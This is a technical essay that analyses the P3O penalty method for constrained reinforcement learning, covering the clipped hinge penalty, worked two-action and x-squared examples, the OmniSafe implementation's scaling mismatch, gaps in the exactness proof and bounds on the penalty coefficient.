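The pseudocode has no step that lowers $\kappa$ and does not use the measured cost to set it. If $\kappa$ carries over between updates, the rule is only a warm-up. Starting from 1 with $\rho = 1.01$, for example, $\kappa$ would reach a cap of 20 after about 300 gradient steps and stay there. Zhang and colleagues list a fixed $\kappa = 20$ for their experiments and give no values for $\rho$ or $\kappa_{\max}$. They report that normalizing the advantages lets one fixed coefficient work across tasks.

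The gradient steps also end early if the policy moves too far from $\pi_k$. The pseudocode measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The listed range for the divergence is 0 to 0.01, but only the upper limit has any effect because a KL divergence can't be negative. The clip range is $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$.

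In the paper's Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost for leaving a narrow safe region. Each update uses 30,000 steps in rollouts of 1,000 steps, so the estimate of $J_C(\pi_k)$ comes from about 30 rollouts. A full run of 10 million steps has about 333 updates.

### What the hinge does during an update

At the first gradient step, every ratio is 1, so the cost surrogate is the average of the old policy's cost advantages over its own actions, which is zero by definition. This leaves only $(1-\gamma)(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$ inside the hinge, and this term stays fixed for the whole update.

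Suppose the limit is 25, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the policy has a discounted cost of 20. The hinge's input is −0.05, so its output is zero and the first step is an ordinary PPO step. As the policy changes, the cost surrogate may rise, but the penalty stays at zero until the surrogate reaches 0.05, which is the remaining budget of 5 multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Beyond that point, the loss gradient includes $\kappa$ times the gradient of the surrogate. If a step brings the surrogate back below 0.05, the penalty returns to zero.

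P3O's penalty can act before a violation happens, because the hinge responds to the predicted cost of the policy being optimized, which the agent hasn't yet run. If the prediction is accurate, the penalty can keep a feasible policy from ever exceeding the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that the penalty acts only after a violation, which makes the change in the loss abrupt. They are right that the change is abrupt. P3O also gives no incentive to leave a margin, since the penalty's gradient is the same for a policy just below the limit as for one far below it.

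If the policy instead starts with a cost of 30, the input to the hinge is 0.05 and the penalty applies from the first step. The slope of the hinge is $\kappa$ everywhere above the limit, so the penalty's gradient is initially as strong for an excess of 5 as for an excess of 50. A larger excess only makes the penalty apply for longer.

Errors in the cost estimate can also turn the hinge penalty on or off when they shouldn't. Suppose that costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 and that the policy's true cost is 3 below the limit. An average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, so roughly three in ten updates would begin with the penalty on even though the policy satisfies the constraint. If the estimate is too low, a policy that violates the constraint can get an update that only optimizes reward.

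### The two-action example, update by update

In this example, $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\kappa = 1.5$, and the starting policy takes the risky action with probability $p = 0.6$. The penalty coefficient $\kappa$ is above the threshold $\lambda^* = 1$. There is only one decision, so the factor $1-\gamma$ drops out and the excess inside the hinge starts at $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

The risky action has an advantage of 0.4 and the safe action has an advantage of −0.6, for reward and cost alike. As $p$ falls, the risky action's ratio $p/0.6$ reaches 0.8 at $p = 0.48$. The safe action's ratio $(1-p)/0.4$ reaches 1.2 earlier, at $p = 0.52$. For $p$ up to 0.68, where reward clipping begins, the loss is

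$$\mathcal{L}(p) = (0.6 - p) + 1.5\left[0.4\max(p,\, 0.48) - 0.6\min(1-p,\, 0.48) + 0.2\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the clipped cost excess. It never falls below 0.104, so the penalty stays on throughout the update. The slopes with respect to $p$ are as follows:

| Range of $p$ | Reward loss | Clipped cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.68 | −1 | 1 | $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ |
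| 0.48 to 0.52 | −1 | 0.4 | $-1 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = -0.4$ |
| below 0.48 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The loss rises with $p$ from 0.52 to 0.68 and keeps rising above 0.68. Below 0.52, lowering $p$ raises the loss, because the samples of the safe action no longer count as reducing cost. The loss is therefore lowest at $p = 0.52$, where it is 0.26, compared with 0.3 at the start of the update. At the constrained optimum, $p = 0.4$, the loss is 0.356, which is higher than at the start.

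The second update uses new data collected at $p = 0.52$, so the ratios return to 1 and the excess is 0.12. The advantages are now 0.48 and −0.52. The safe action's ratio reaches 1.2 when its probability is $1.2 \times 0.48 = 0.576$, which means $p = 0.424$. The loss has a slope of 0.5 just above this point and $-1 + 1.5 \times 0.48 = -0.28$ just below it, so the minimum is at 0.424.

In the third update, the excess is only 0.024. The hinge reaches zero at $p = 0.4$, well before the first clip at $p = 0.339$. The slope is 0.5 above 0.4 and −1 below it, so the minimum is at $p = 0.4$, the constrained optimum. A fourth update starting there would leave the policy unchanged.

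So the exactness theorem does not apply to the clipped loss of a single update. Although $\kappa$ is above the threshold, the minimizers of the first two losses are infeasible. The policy still reaches the constrained optimum because each update begins with all ratios at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order, as Schulman and colleagues note. The slope at the start of every update from an infeasible $p$ is therefore $-1 + \kappa$. This is positive for any $\kappa$ above 1, so lowering $p$ reduces the loss.

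A larger coefficient speeds this up. With $\kappa$ above 2.5, the slope between 0.48 and 0.52 becomes positive and the first minimum moves to 0.48. No coefficient moves it lower, because the clipped cost is flat below 0.48. At $\kappa = 20$, the exact minimizers are 0.48 and then 0.4, so two updates are enough.

These figures assume each update finds the exact minimum. With the listed KL limit of 0.01 and small gradient steps, the first update would stop near $p = 0.53$, the second would stop near 0.46, and the third would still reach 0.4. Large gradient steps could overshoot, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further.

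### How the OmniSafe code differs

OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. Its version of P3O matters because other researchers use it for comparisons: Hazra and colleagues, for example, adapted all their baselines from the library, including P3O. The reward term comes from the library's PPO, but the penalty is

$$\kappa \max\left\{0,\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(\theta) A_C\right] + \left(\bar{C}_{\text{ep}} - d\right)\right\},$$

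where $\bar{C}_{\text{ep}}$ is the average cost of recent episodes. The coefficient $\kappa$ is fixed, with no growth rule.

The cost surrogate isn't clipped, and OmniSafe's documentation page *Penalty Function Algorithms* describes it the same way. This helps in the two-action example because the unclipped surrogate is exact when there is only one state, so the minimum of the first loss is already at $p = 0.4$. With many states, the surrogate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the policy that collected the data, and clipping would remove the incentive to rely on it there. Reward clipping doesn't limit a move that lowers both reward and cost. With a large $\kappa$, the main limit on such a move is an optional KL check, which the OmniSafe training loop makes after each pass through the batch.

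The offset makes a larger difference. OmniSafe sums each episode's costs without discounting, and the penalty uses that total without the factor $1-\gamma$, but the advantages are still discounted and averaged per step. With an excess of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the paper's formula gives an offset of about 0.05, while the code gives 5.

The penalty switches off only if the surrogate falls to −5, which on the surrogate's scale corresponds to a drop of 500 in discounted cost. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the penalty will rarely switch off during an update that begins above the limit, even if the policy has already become feasible.

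The same mismatch affects updates that begin below the limit. If the average episode cost is 5 below the limit, the surrogate would have to rise to 5 before the penalty switched on, so the whole update usually optimizes reward alone. Unless the average cost is very close to the limit, the code in effect applies the penalty either throughout an update or not at all. The paper's hinge can switch the penalty on or off partway through an update and stop the policy near the limit.

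This coarser switching could make the policy alternate between exceeding the limit and overcorrecting. Hazra and colleagues attribute P3O's weaker returns in some of their tests to a sharp change in the gradient near the constraint boundary. They used OmniSafe's implementation of P3O, which may account for part of this sharp change, but they don't test this.

The cost average can also lag behind the policy. OmniSafe averages costs over the last 50 episodes. With 30 episodes per update, as in Zhang and colleagues' Circle task, 20 of the 50 would come from an earlier policy. The average stays fixed during the update, but the code splits the batch into random subsets, called minibatches, and applies the hinge to each one separately, so some minibatches can trigger the penalty close to the limit while others don't.

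OmniSafe uses undiscounted cost because benchmarks usually state limits per episode. Zhang and colleagues also plot average episode cost against the limit, even though their formulas define $J_C$ with discounting. A steady cost of 0.05 per step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps, but to only about 5 with discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a limit of 50 on discounted cost would allow a steady 0.5 per step, or 500 per episode. Enforcing an episode limit therefore requires converting either the limit or the measured excess to the scale of the surrogate. For a long episode with a steady cost, dividing the episode excess by the number of steps would do this approximately.

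Hazra and colleagues' own loss keeps the scales consistent by instead multiplying the cost surrogate by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and leaving $J_C(\pi_k) - d$ as it is, so the penalty changes over at the same point as in Zhang and colleagues' formula. But they don't rescale the reward term, so coefficients from the two papers are not directly comparable. Above the limit, a coefficient of 1 in their loss has the same weight as $\kappa = 100$ in P3O when $\gamma = 0.99$.

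Milosevic and colleagues include a factor of $1-\gamma$ in their definitions of both costs and advantages, then add the surrogate directly to the cost. Taken literally, this makes the surrogate too small by a factor of $1-\gamma$, because that factor should appear only once in the performance difference lemma.

### Several costs and several agents

With several constraints, each cost's hinge has its own clipped surrogate, limit and prediction network, so the hinges switch on and off independently. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with cost limits of 25 for entering hazards and 20 for hitting pillars. Early in training, the agent exceeded the hazard limit but seldom reached a pillar, so only the hazard penalty was needed. As the agent learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet. With only one hinge, the agent met that hinge's limit and exceeded the other.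 With both hinges, it met both limits by the end of training.

The multi-agent version, MAP3O, applies the loss to a team whose members share one reward and one cost but see different parts of the environment. Each agent acts only on its own observations, and a recurrent network lets it use past ones. In the decentralized form, each agent trains its own policy and prediction networks. In the centralized form, the prediction networks receive all the agents' observations during training. Zhang and colleagues tested both forms on a task in which three agents had to reach three destinations with a limit of 0.5 on the cost of collisions. The centralized form earned more reward and kept more strictly to the limit.

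A shared limit is a problem for the decentralized form because each agent's loss contains the team's whole remaining budget, while its cost surrogate includes only changes in that agent's own policy. If three agents each make changes that would use up the budget, their combined effect is, to first order, three times the budget. If the team is over the limit and each agent tries to remove the whole excess, together they can reduce the cost by more than necessary. Smaller updates reduce both errors, and the next batch of data shows the team's actual cost.

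## Does the exactness proof cover a neural-network policy?

The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover a neural-network policy. Their exactness theorem is about the network's parameters $\theta$, but one step of the proof needs convexity, which a network doesn't provide. The conclusion still holds approximately for the best penalized policy if the network can represent nearly every policy. The theorem doesn't address whether gradient training finds that policy.

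### The gap in the proof

The proof starts from a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the constrained problem. This point meets every limit, and the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero there. Each constraint has a nonnegative multiplier, which is zero if the constraint is not at its limit. Zhang and colleagues then state that the KKT point minimizes the Lagrangian. (They work with losses, so their minimum is a maximum in the notation used here.) A zero gradient doesn't imply this, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and maxima of their Lagrangian. Concavity justifies the same step in line 3 of the convex proof. Zhang and colleagues can't appeal to concavity, since they call the problem non-convex and criticize earlier methods for replacing it with a convex approximation.

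A solution can satisfy the KKT conditions without maximizing the Lagrangian. Suppose we maximize $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, subject to $x \le 1$. The solution is $x = 1$, and the multiplier is the slope of the reward there, which is 2. The Lagrangian $x^2 - 2(x - 1)$ has zero gradient at $x = 1$, as the KKT conditions require, but that point is its minimum. The Lagrangian equals 1 there and 5 at $x = 3$.

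With $\kappa = 3$, the coefficient is above the multiplier, so $x = 1$ should be the only optimum under the theorem. But the penalized objective is 1 at $x = 1$ and $9 - 3 \times 2 = 3$ at $x = 3$, so $x = 3$ is the global optimum and $x = 1$ is only a local one. Between them, the objective falls to a minimum of 0.75 at $x = 1.5$, so gradient ascent from $x = 2$ reaches $x = 3$.

For $x = 1$ to be the global optimum, the penalty must exceed the gain in reward at every infeasible point, so $\kappa(x - 1) > x^2 - 1$. Dividing by $x - 1$ gives $\kappa > x + 1$, and at $x = 3$ this means $\kappa > 4$. In terms of $v(u)$, the best reward under a limit of $u$, the general threshold is

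$$\sup_{u > d} \frac{v(u) - v(d)}{u - d}.$$

This is the steepest average rate at which exceeding the limit can add reward. When $v$ is concave, it equals the slope at the limit, $\lambda^*$. Here $v(u) = u^2$ curves upwards, and the average slope from 1 to 3 is 4. For a broad class of problems, *Smooth Exact Penalty Functions* (2018) connects global exactness to a bound of this kind, called "calmness from below".

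Even with $\kappa = 5$, $x = 3$ is still a local optimum, because the reward's slope there is 6. The objective rises all the way from $x = 3$ back to $x = 1$ only when $\kappa$ is at least 6. At exactly $\kappa = 2$, $x = 1$ isn't even a local optimum, whereas in a convex problem it would still be among the optima when $\kappa$ equals the threshold. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) has another example of this failure at the threshold.

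Zhang and colleagues describe their multiplier as the solution of the dual problem, which is the $\lambda$ that minimizes the maximum of the Lagrangian. The theorem still fails under this reading. In the $x^2$ problem, the maximum is the larger of $\lambda$ at $x = 0$ and $9 - 2\lambda$ at $x = 3$, so the dual solution is $\lambda = 3$ with a value of 3. A penalty coefficient of 3.5 is larger than this $\lambda$, but the penalized objective is still maximized at $x = 3$. The difference between the dual value of 3 and the true optimal value of 1 is the duality gap.

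### Over all policies, a CMDP is a linear program

A CMDP has a structure that the $x^2$ problem lacks. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state–action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies,

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

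and expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in $\rho$. The frequencies must also be consistent with the environment: the time spent in each state has to equal the share of runs that start there plus the flow from other states. These conditions are linear too, so finding the best $\rho$ is a linear program. Milosevic and colleagues write it out and recover the policy by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$.

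The convex theorem therefore applies with $\rho$ in place of $x$. With finitely many states and actions, a finite multiplier exists if some policy is feasible, even if none is strictly below the limit.

This linearity doesn't hold for action probabilities. Suppose an agent enters a room with probability $p$, at a cost of 1, and once inside presses a button with probability $q$, for a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is $pq$ and its expected cost is $p$. One policy always does both, and another never does either. Averaging their action probabilities gives $p = q = 1/2$ and an expected reward of 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures gives an expected reward of 1/2. The policy with that average occupancy enters half the time and always presses the button once inside, because only the first policy enters the room.

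With a cost limit of 1/3, the best policy has $p = 1/3$ and $q = 1$, and any $\kappa$ above 1 makes it the only optimum of the penalized problem. Suppose the network can't distinguish the two situations and must use one probability $x$ for both. The reward becomes $x^2$ and the cost $x$, which is the earlier counterexample on a smaller scale. The multiplier is 2/3, but global exactness needs a coefficient above 4/3. At $\kappa = 1.2$, the penalty is exact for the unrestricted agent, but the restricted agent maximizes the penalized objective at $x = 1$, where the cost is three times the limit.

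### How much a limited network can lose

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to continuous states and actions. It proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible. The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies under two different limits. Some policy has that average occupancy, and its reward and cost are the averages of the two policies' rewards and costs, so $v$ is concave.

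A zero duality gap supplies the step missing from the P3O proof. With no gap, no policy's Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ exceeds the constrained optimum's reward. The constrained optimum reaches that value, so it maximizes the Lagrangian, and the rest of the exactness proof follows for any $\kappa > \lambda^*$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the same result to rule out non-concavity as the reason fixed reward weights fail.

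For networks, Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can approximate any policy to within $\eta$, where $\eta$ is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. If rewards are at most $B_R$ in size and costs at most $B_C$, their theorem says that the network's dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\left(B_R + \lambda_\eta B_C\right)\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

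where $\lambda_\eta$ is the multiplier under a slightly tighter limit. They conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network.

This bound is too small by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when returns are discounted totals, as they are in the paper. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves, the cost limit doesn't bind, and the network can't make the probability of leaving lower than 0.005 per step. Then $\eta = 0.01$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the published bound allows a loss of at most 1, but the network's best return is about 67 instead of 100. The paper's lemma bounds the difference in occupancy by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and converting occupancy to return divides by $1-\gamma$ again. With the correct factor of $\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, the guarantee is useful only for very accurate networks. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 out of a possible 100 requires $\eta = 0.0001$ if $B_R$,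 $B_C$ and the multiplier are all 1.

A small gap still gives approximate exactness. Let $\Delta$ be the duality gap for the policies that the network can represent, and $\lambda$ the dual solution. If a policy with excess cost $h$ maximizes the penalized objective, its reward must be at least $\kappa h$ above the constrained optimum. By the definition of the dual value, it can be at most $\Delta + \lambda h$ above. So for $\kappa > \lambda$,

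$$h \le \frac{\Delta}{\kappa - \lambda}.$$

In the $x^2$ problem, with $\Delta = 2$, $\lambda = 3$ and $\kappa = 4$, the bound is 2, which equals the excess at $x = 3$. With a gap of 2, a multiplier of 1 and P3O's $\kappa = 20$, the excess in discounted cost is at most about 0.11.

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of a limited policy in a grid world. The agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They limited the policy by merging neighboring cells so that it had to treat them alike. The duality gap grew as the cells became coarser, and with very coarse cells the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

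They also point out that most networks in use are not universal approximators of distributions, because they output only a mean and sometimes a variance for each action. Such a policy can't swerve left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6 without often driving straight ahead. This matters especially for constrained problems, whose optimal policy may have to randomize between very different actions.

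The result also depends on a single fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must handle the worst case when transition probabilities are known only to lie in a range. It gives an example where the duality gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

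### Convex in the policy but not in the weights

Milosevic and colleagues avoid the occupancy measure by proving exactness for one update at a time. Their algorithm, C3PO, is a variant of P3O that lets each update use only a fraction of the remaining cost budget. The proof says that the update problem is "concave-convex" in the policy and then applies the convex theorem. This is correct for the surrogate, which keeps the old policy's state frequencies $\rho_k(s)$:

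$$\sum_s \rho_k(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

Only $\pi(a|s)$ in this sum depends on the new policy, so the sum is linear in the policy. The KL limit on the size of the update is convex. The argument also covers P3O's surrogate before clipping. In both cases, $\kappa$ must exceed the multiplier of that update's problem, which can differ from the CMDP's multiplier.

Fixing the state frequencies makes the problem convex by leaving out interactions between decisions. In the room example, with old probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, the surrogate estimates the change in reward as $q_k(p - p_k) + p_k(q - q_k)$. The true change has an additional term, $(p - p_k)(q - q_k)$, because entering more often makes pressing the button more valuable.

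However, training changes the network's weights, and the policy isn't linear in them. Even with a single weight $\theta$ and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, the reward in the two-action example is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither concave nor convex. At $p = 0.999$ and $\kappa = 2$, the penalized objective has a slope of −1 in $p$ but only about −0.001 in $\theta$, so plain gradient steps barely move a policy that is far over the limit. This one-weight example has no false optimum, but there can be some with many weights. Milosevic and colleagues motivate C3PO by warning that reaching a curved, non-convex constraint boundary too early can lead to poor local optima.

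### Where gradient training can stop

A gradient method searches for stationary points, where no small change in the weights improves the objective to first order. *A Globally Convergent Penalty-Based Gauss-Newton Algorithm with Applications* (2019) notes that if a stationary point of the penalized objective is feasible and the penalty coefficient is large enough, it is also a stationary point of the original constrained problem. So a P3O run that converges to a point within the constraint limit may have found a local constrained optimum, though not necessarily a good one.

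The squared hinge penalty has zero gradient at every feasible policy, so a feasible policy is stationary only if the reward's gradient is also zero there. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (2022) observes that often no feasible point satisfies this condition, in which case every stationary point is infeasible, whatever the penalty coefficient.

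With the plain hinge, training can also settle at points above the limit. Raising $\kappa$ removes some of these points, as it does $x = 3$ in the $x^2$ problem, but not those where the cost itself has a local minimum. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on the right and scrapes the kerb, while passing on the left would have zero cost. If small changes to the steering move the car towards the obstacle, they raise the cost, and a larger penalty makes it harder for training to leave the current policy. Zhang and colleagues' claim that P3O accepts any initial policy is true in the sense that the loss is always defined, but it doesn't mean that training from any initial policy will reach a feasible one.

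### Updates that cannot meet the limit

Suppose the cost is 60, the cost limit is 25, and one update can lower the cost by at most 5 before reaching the KL limit. No policy that the update can reach satisfies the cost constraint, so the constrained update has no solution and no multiplier, and the exactness theorem does not apply.

The penalized update still has a solution. Every policy within reach is over the limit, so the hinge is always on, and apart from a constant the objective is

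$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa J_C(\pi).$$

This is the fixed reward weight that P3O was meant to replace. This weight lowers the cost if $\kappa$ exceeds the rate at which reward rises with cost near the current policy. That rate can be higher than $\lambda^*$. In the $x^2$ problem, the rate is 5.6 at $x = 2.8$, so small steps with $\kappa = 5$ move away from the limit even though $\kappa = 5$ is large enough for global exactness.

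Optimization software has long used the same technique. Sequential quadratic programming solves a nonlinear problem through a series of simpler subproblems, each with a quadratic model of the objective and linear models of the constraints. The linear constraints can be impossible to satisfy together even when the original constraints are feasible. SNOPT, a widely used solver, then switches to an "elastic mode" that replaces the constraints with hinge-type penalties. *Deep FlexQP* (2025), which traces the technique to 1975, states that the relaxed subproblem has the same solution as the unrelaxed one if the unrelaxed one is feasible and the penalties are large enough. Otherwise, the relaxed subproblem serves to reduce the constraint violation.

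P3O is closer to a variant that is elastic at every step. *Majorization-minimization procedures and convergence of SQP methods for semi-algebraic and tame programs* (2014), which attributes the variant to Fletcher in the 1980s, gives its subproblem for minimizing $f$ subject to $f_i \le 0$. Up to a constant, the next point $y$ minimizes

$$\langle\nabla f(x),\, y - x\rangle + \beta\sum_i \max\left(0,\; f_i(x) + \langle\nabla f_i(x),\, y - x\rangle\right) + \frac{c}{2}\|y - x\|^2.$$

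P3O's loss has the same parts: a local model of the reward, a hinge on a local model of each cost, and a restraint on step size. P3O restrains the step with clipping and the KL check instead of the squared distance.

SNOPT enters its elastic mode only after it detects an infeasible or unbounded subproblem, according to *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control* (2023). Some penalty methods also report failure explicitly. For example, the algorithm in *Inexact Sequential Quadratic Optimization with Penalty Parameter Updates Within the QP Solve* (2018) is designed to return a stationary point of the total violation as a certificate when the constraints are infeasible. P3O has no test for infeasibility, so when a run stays above the limit, the user can't tell whether the limit is unattainable, the penalty coefficient is too small or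 training is stuck.

### Hidden convexity

Ruling out false optima takes an assumption about how weights determine behavior. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use one called hidden convexity. They study an agent that should spread its visits as evenly as possible over states and actions while satisfying a constraint, and their appendix treats general problems of the form

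$$\min_\theta H_1(c(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_2(c(\theta)) \le 0.$$

For a policy, $c(\theta)$ is the occupancy measure. The functions $H_1$ and $H_2$ must be convex, the possible values of $c$ must form a convex set, and $c$ must be invertible with

$$\|c(\theta) - c(\theta')\| \ge \mu\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for some $\mu > 0$. Any change in the weights then changes the occupancy measure by at least a proportional amount.

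Under these conditions, every suboptimal policy has a better one nearby. Along the straight line from the current occupancy measure to the optimal one, the penalized loss is never higher than the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends, so any step toward the optimum lowers it. A small step along this line corresponds to a small change in the network's weights. Every local optimum is therefore global, so there are no suboptimal local optima, even among policies that violate the constraint.

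Wolf and colleagues also assume that the duality gap is zero, which lets them turn a nearly optimal penalized loss into bounds on reward and constraint violation. They then bound the number of exact gradient evaluations needed to bring both the objective error and the constraint violation below $\tau$. The rates below omit logarithmic factors.

| Penalty | Objective and constraint | Coefficient | Evaluations |
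|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | non-smooth | fixed, at least $2\lambda^* + 2$ | $\tau^{-3}$ |
| Squared hinge | non-smooth | proportional to $1/\tau$ | $\tau^{-6}$ |
| Squared hinge | smooth | proportional to $1/\tau$ | $\tau^{-2}$ |

For non-smooth problems, a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the bound by 1,000 with the hinge and by a million with the squared hinge. The hinge's rate matches the known rate for unconstrained non-smooth problems. For smooth problems, the squared hinge has the better bound, because the plain hinge adds a corner to an otherwise smooth objective. The theory therefore only partly supports P3O's choice of penalty.

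Wolf and colleagues' main theorem covers the squared hinge with sampled data. It needs about $\tau^{-2}$ updates with $\tau^{-4}$ trajectories each, or $\tau^{-6}$ trajectories in total, and it applies to the final policy rather than an average over all policies in the run. They consider the batch size conservative, since much smaller batches worked in their grid-world tests. Their result for the unsquared hinge assumes exact gradients and an algorithm that adds a squared-distance term to each subproblem, so it doesn't cover P3O's clipping or sampling errors. The unsquared-hinge result is still recent progress. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) reported that constraints complicate the analysis significantly, and it reported no known satisfactory treatment of several standard methods.

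Wolf and colleagues verify hidden convexity for a softmax policy with a separate weight for each state–action pair. They fix one weight per state at zero, because adding the same number to every weight in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The other weights must be bounded, and every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state. The bound on the weights matters because $\mu$ shrinks as policies become nearly deterministic, and the number of steps in the theorems grows with $1/\mu^2$.

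An ordinary neural network doesn't satisfy the assumption. In a network with ReLU units, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same. Scaling by factors closer to 1 does too, so different weights arbitrarily close together can produce identical policies, and $c$ isn't invertible even locally. Wolf and colleagues ran their method on two continuous-control tasks, which they describe as beyond their theory.

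## How large must the coefficient be?

The coefficient must be larger than $\lambda^*$, the slope of $v(u)$ at the actual limit, where $v(u)$ is the best reward attainable under limit $u$. This slope usually rises as the limit tightens, because the best policy first cuts the costs that earn the least reward.

In the dial example, $v(u) = \sqrt{u}$ has a slope of 0.79 at a limit of 0.4, 1.58 at 0.1 and 5 at 0.01. A coefficient of 2 is enough for the first two limits. With the same coefficient and a limit of 0.01, the penalized objective peaks at $x = 0.0625$, over six times the limit.

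When there are finitely many states and actions, $v$ is piecewise linear, so its slope changes in jumps. Suppose the two-action example also has a third action with reward 0.6 and cost 0.2. For limits below 0.2, the best policy mixes this action with the safe one, and each extra unit of cost adds 3 to the reward. For limits between 0.2 and 1, it mixes the third action with the risky one, and each extra unit adds only 0.5. A coefficient of 1 is therefore large enough to enforce a limit of 0.4 but not a limit of 0.1, for which the agent takes the third action every time and incurs twice the permitted cost.

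### A bound from a known safe policy

Nobody knows $v$ before training, but a single policy with a cost strictly below the limit is enough to bound its slope. Call this policy $\pi_s$. The constrained optimum $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so

$$J_R(\pi_s) + \lambda^*\left(d - J_C(\pi_s)\right) \le J_R(\pi^*),$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_s)}{d - J_C(\pi_s)}.$$

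The numerator is the reward gap between the two policies, and the denominator is the safe policy's slack. Zangwill's 1967 threshold is this bound with 1 added to the numerator.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$. Every return is then between 0 and 100, so the gap is at most 100. If the cost limit is 25 and the safe policy has a cost of 21, its slack is 4 and $\lambda^*$ is at most $100/4 = 25$, so any coefficient above 25 is enough.

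This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the safe policy earns nothing and the optimum earns the maximum. If the safe policy earns 60, the bound falls to 10. An ordinary PPO run that ignores cost can lower the bound further, because a well-trained unconstrained policy should earn at least as much as the constrained optimum. If that run earns 80, the bound falls to 5.

The bound is tight in the two-action example. Always taking the safe action gives a gap of 0.4 and a slack of 0.4, so the bound is 1, which equals $\lambda^*$. In the dial example, using $x = 0$ as the safe policy gives a bound of 1.58, twice the true multiplier, while $x = 0.3$ gives 0.85. On a plot of reward against cost, the bound is the slope of the line from the safe policy to the optimum. It is therefore loose when $v$ curves strongly between those two points, or when the safe policy's reward is far below the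 best achievable at the same cost.

A small slack is also hard to measure. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, it takes 900 episodes to reduce the standard error to 1. Even then, if the estimated slack is 4, the true slack could easily be 2 or 6, and with a gap of 100 the bound could be anywhere from 17 to 50.

With several limits, the same inequality shows that the sum of each multiplier times the safe policy's slack on that cost is at most the reward gap. Each multiplier is therefore at most the gap divided by the slack on its cost. In the earlier example with two costs, always taking the safe action gives bounds of 1.75 and 7, compared with true multipliers of 1 and 3.

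*CSPO* assumes that some policy has a minimum amount of slack, and restricts its adaptive multiplier to between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The safe-policy bound gives a $\lambda_{\max}$ large enough that this range contains $\lambda^*$. However, Wolf and colleagues point out that strict feasibility may fail in practice. For example, if the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, no policy has any slack, so the bound is unavailable. The bound also relies on a zero duality gap, so it is not guaranteed to hold when the network can represent few policies.

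### Why a margin helps

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Suppose it stops at a policy $\hat\pi$ that is within $\eta$ of that optimum and exceeds the cost limit by $h$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J_R(\hat\pi) - \kappa h &\ge J_R(\pi^*) - \eta,\\
J_R(\hat\pi) - \lambda^* h &\le J_R(\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line says that $\hat\pi$ is nearly optimal, and the second is the Lagrangian inequality again. Subtracting the second from the first gives $(\kappa - \lambda^*)h \le \eta$, so

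$$h \le \frac{\eta}{\kappa - \lambda^*}.$$

In the two-action example with $\eta = 0.1$, a coefficient of $\kappa = 1.01$ gives a bound of 10 on the violation, which excludes no policy because the cost can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.2 at $\kappa = 1.5$, 0.1 at $\kappa = 2$ and 0.025 at $\kappa = 5$. The policy $p = 0.5$ attains the bound at $\kappa = 2$, where its penalized value is 0.3 instead of 0.4 and it exceeds the limit by 0.1. Wolf and colleagues' condition for the hinge, $\kappa \ge 2\lambda^* + 2$, puts $\kappa$ at least $\lambda^* + 2$ above $\lambda^*$.

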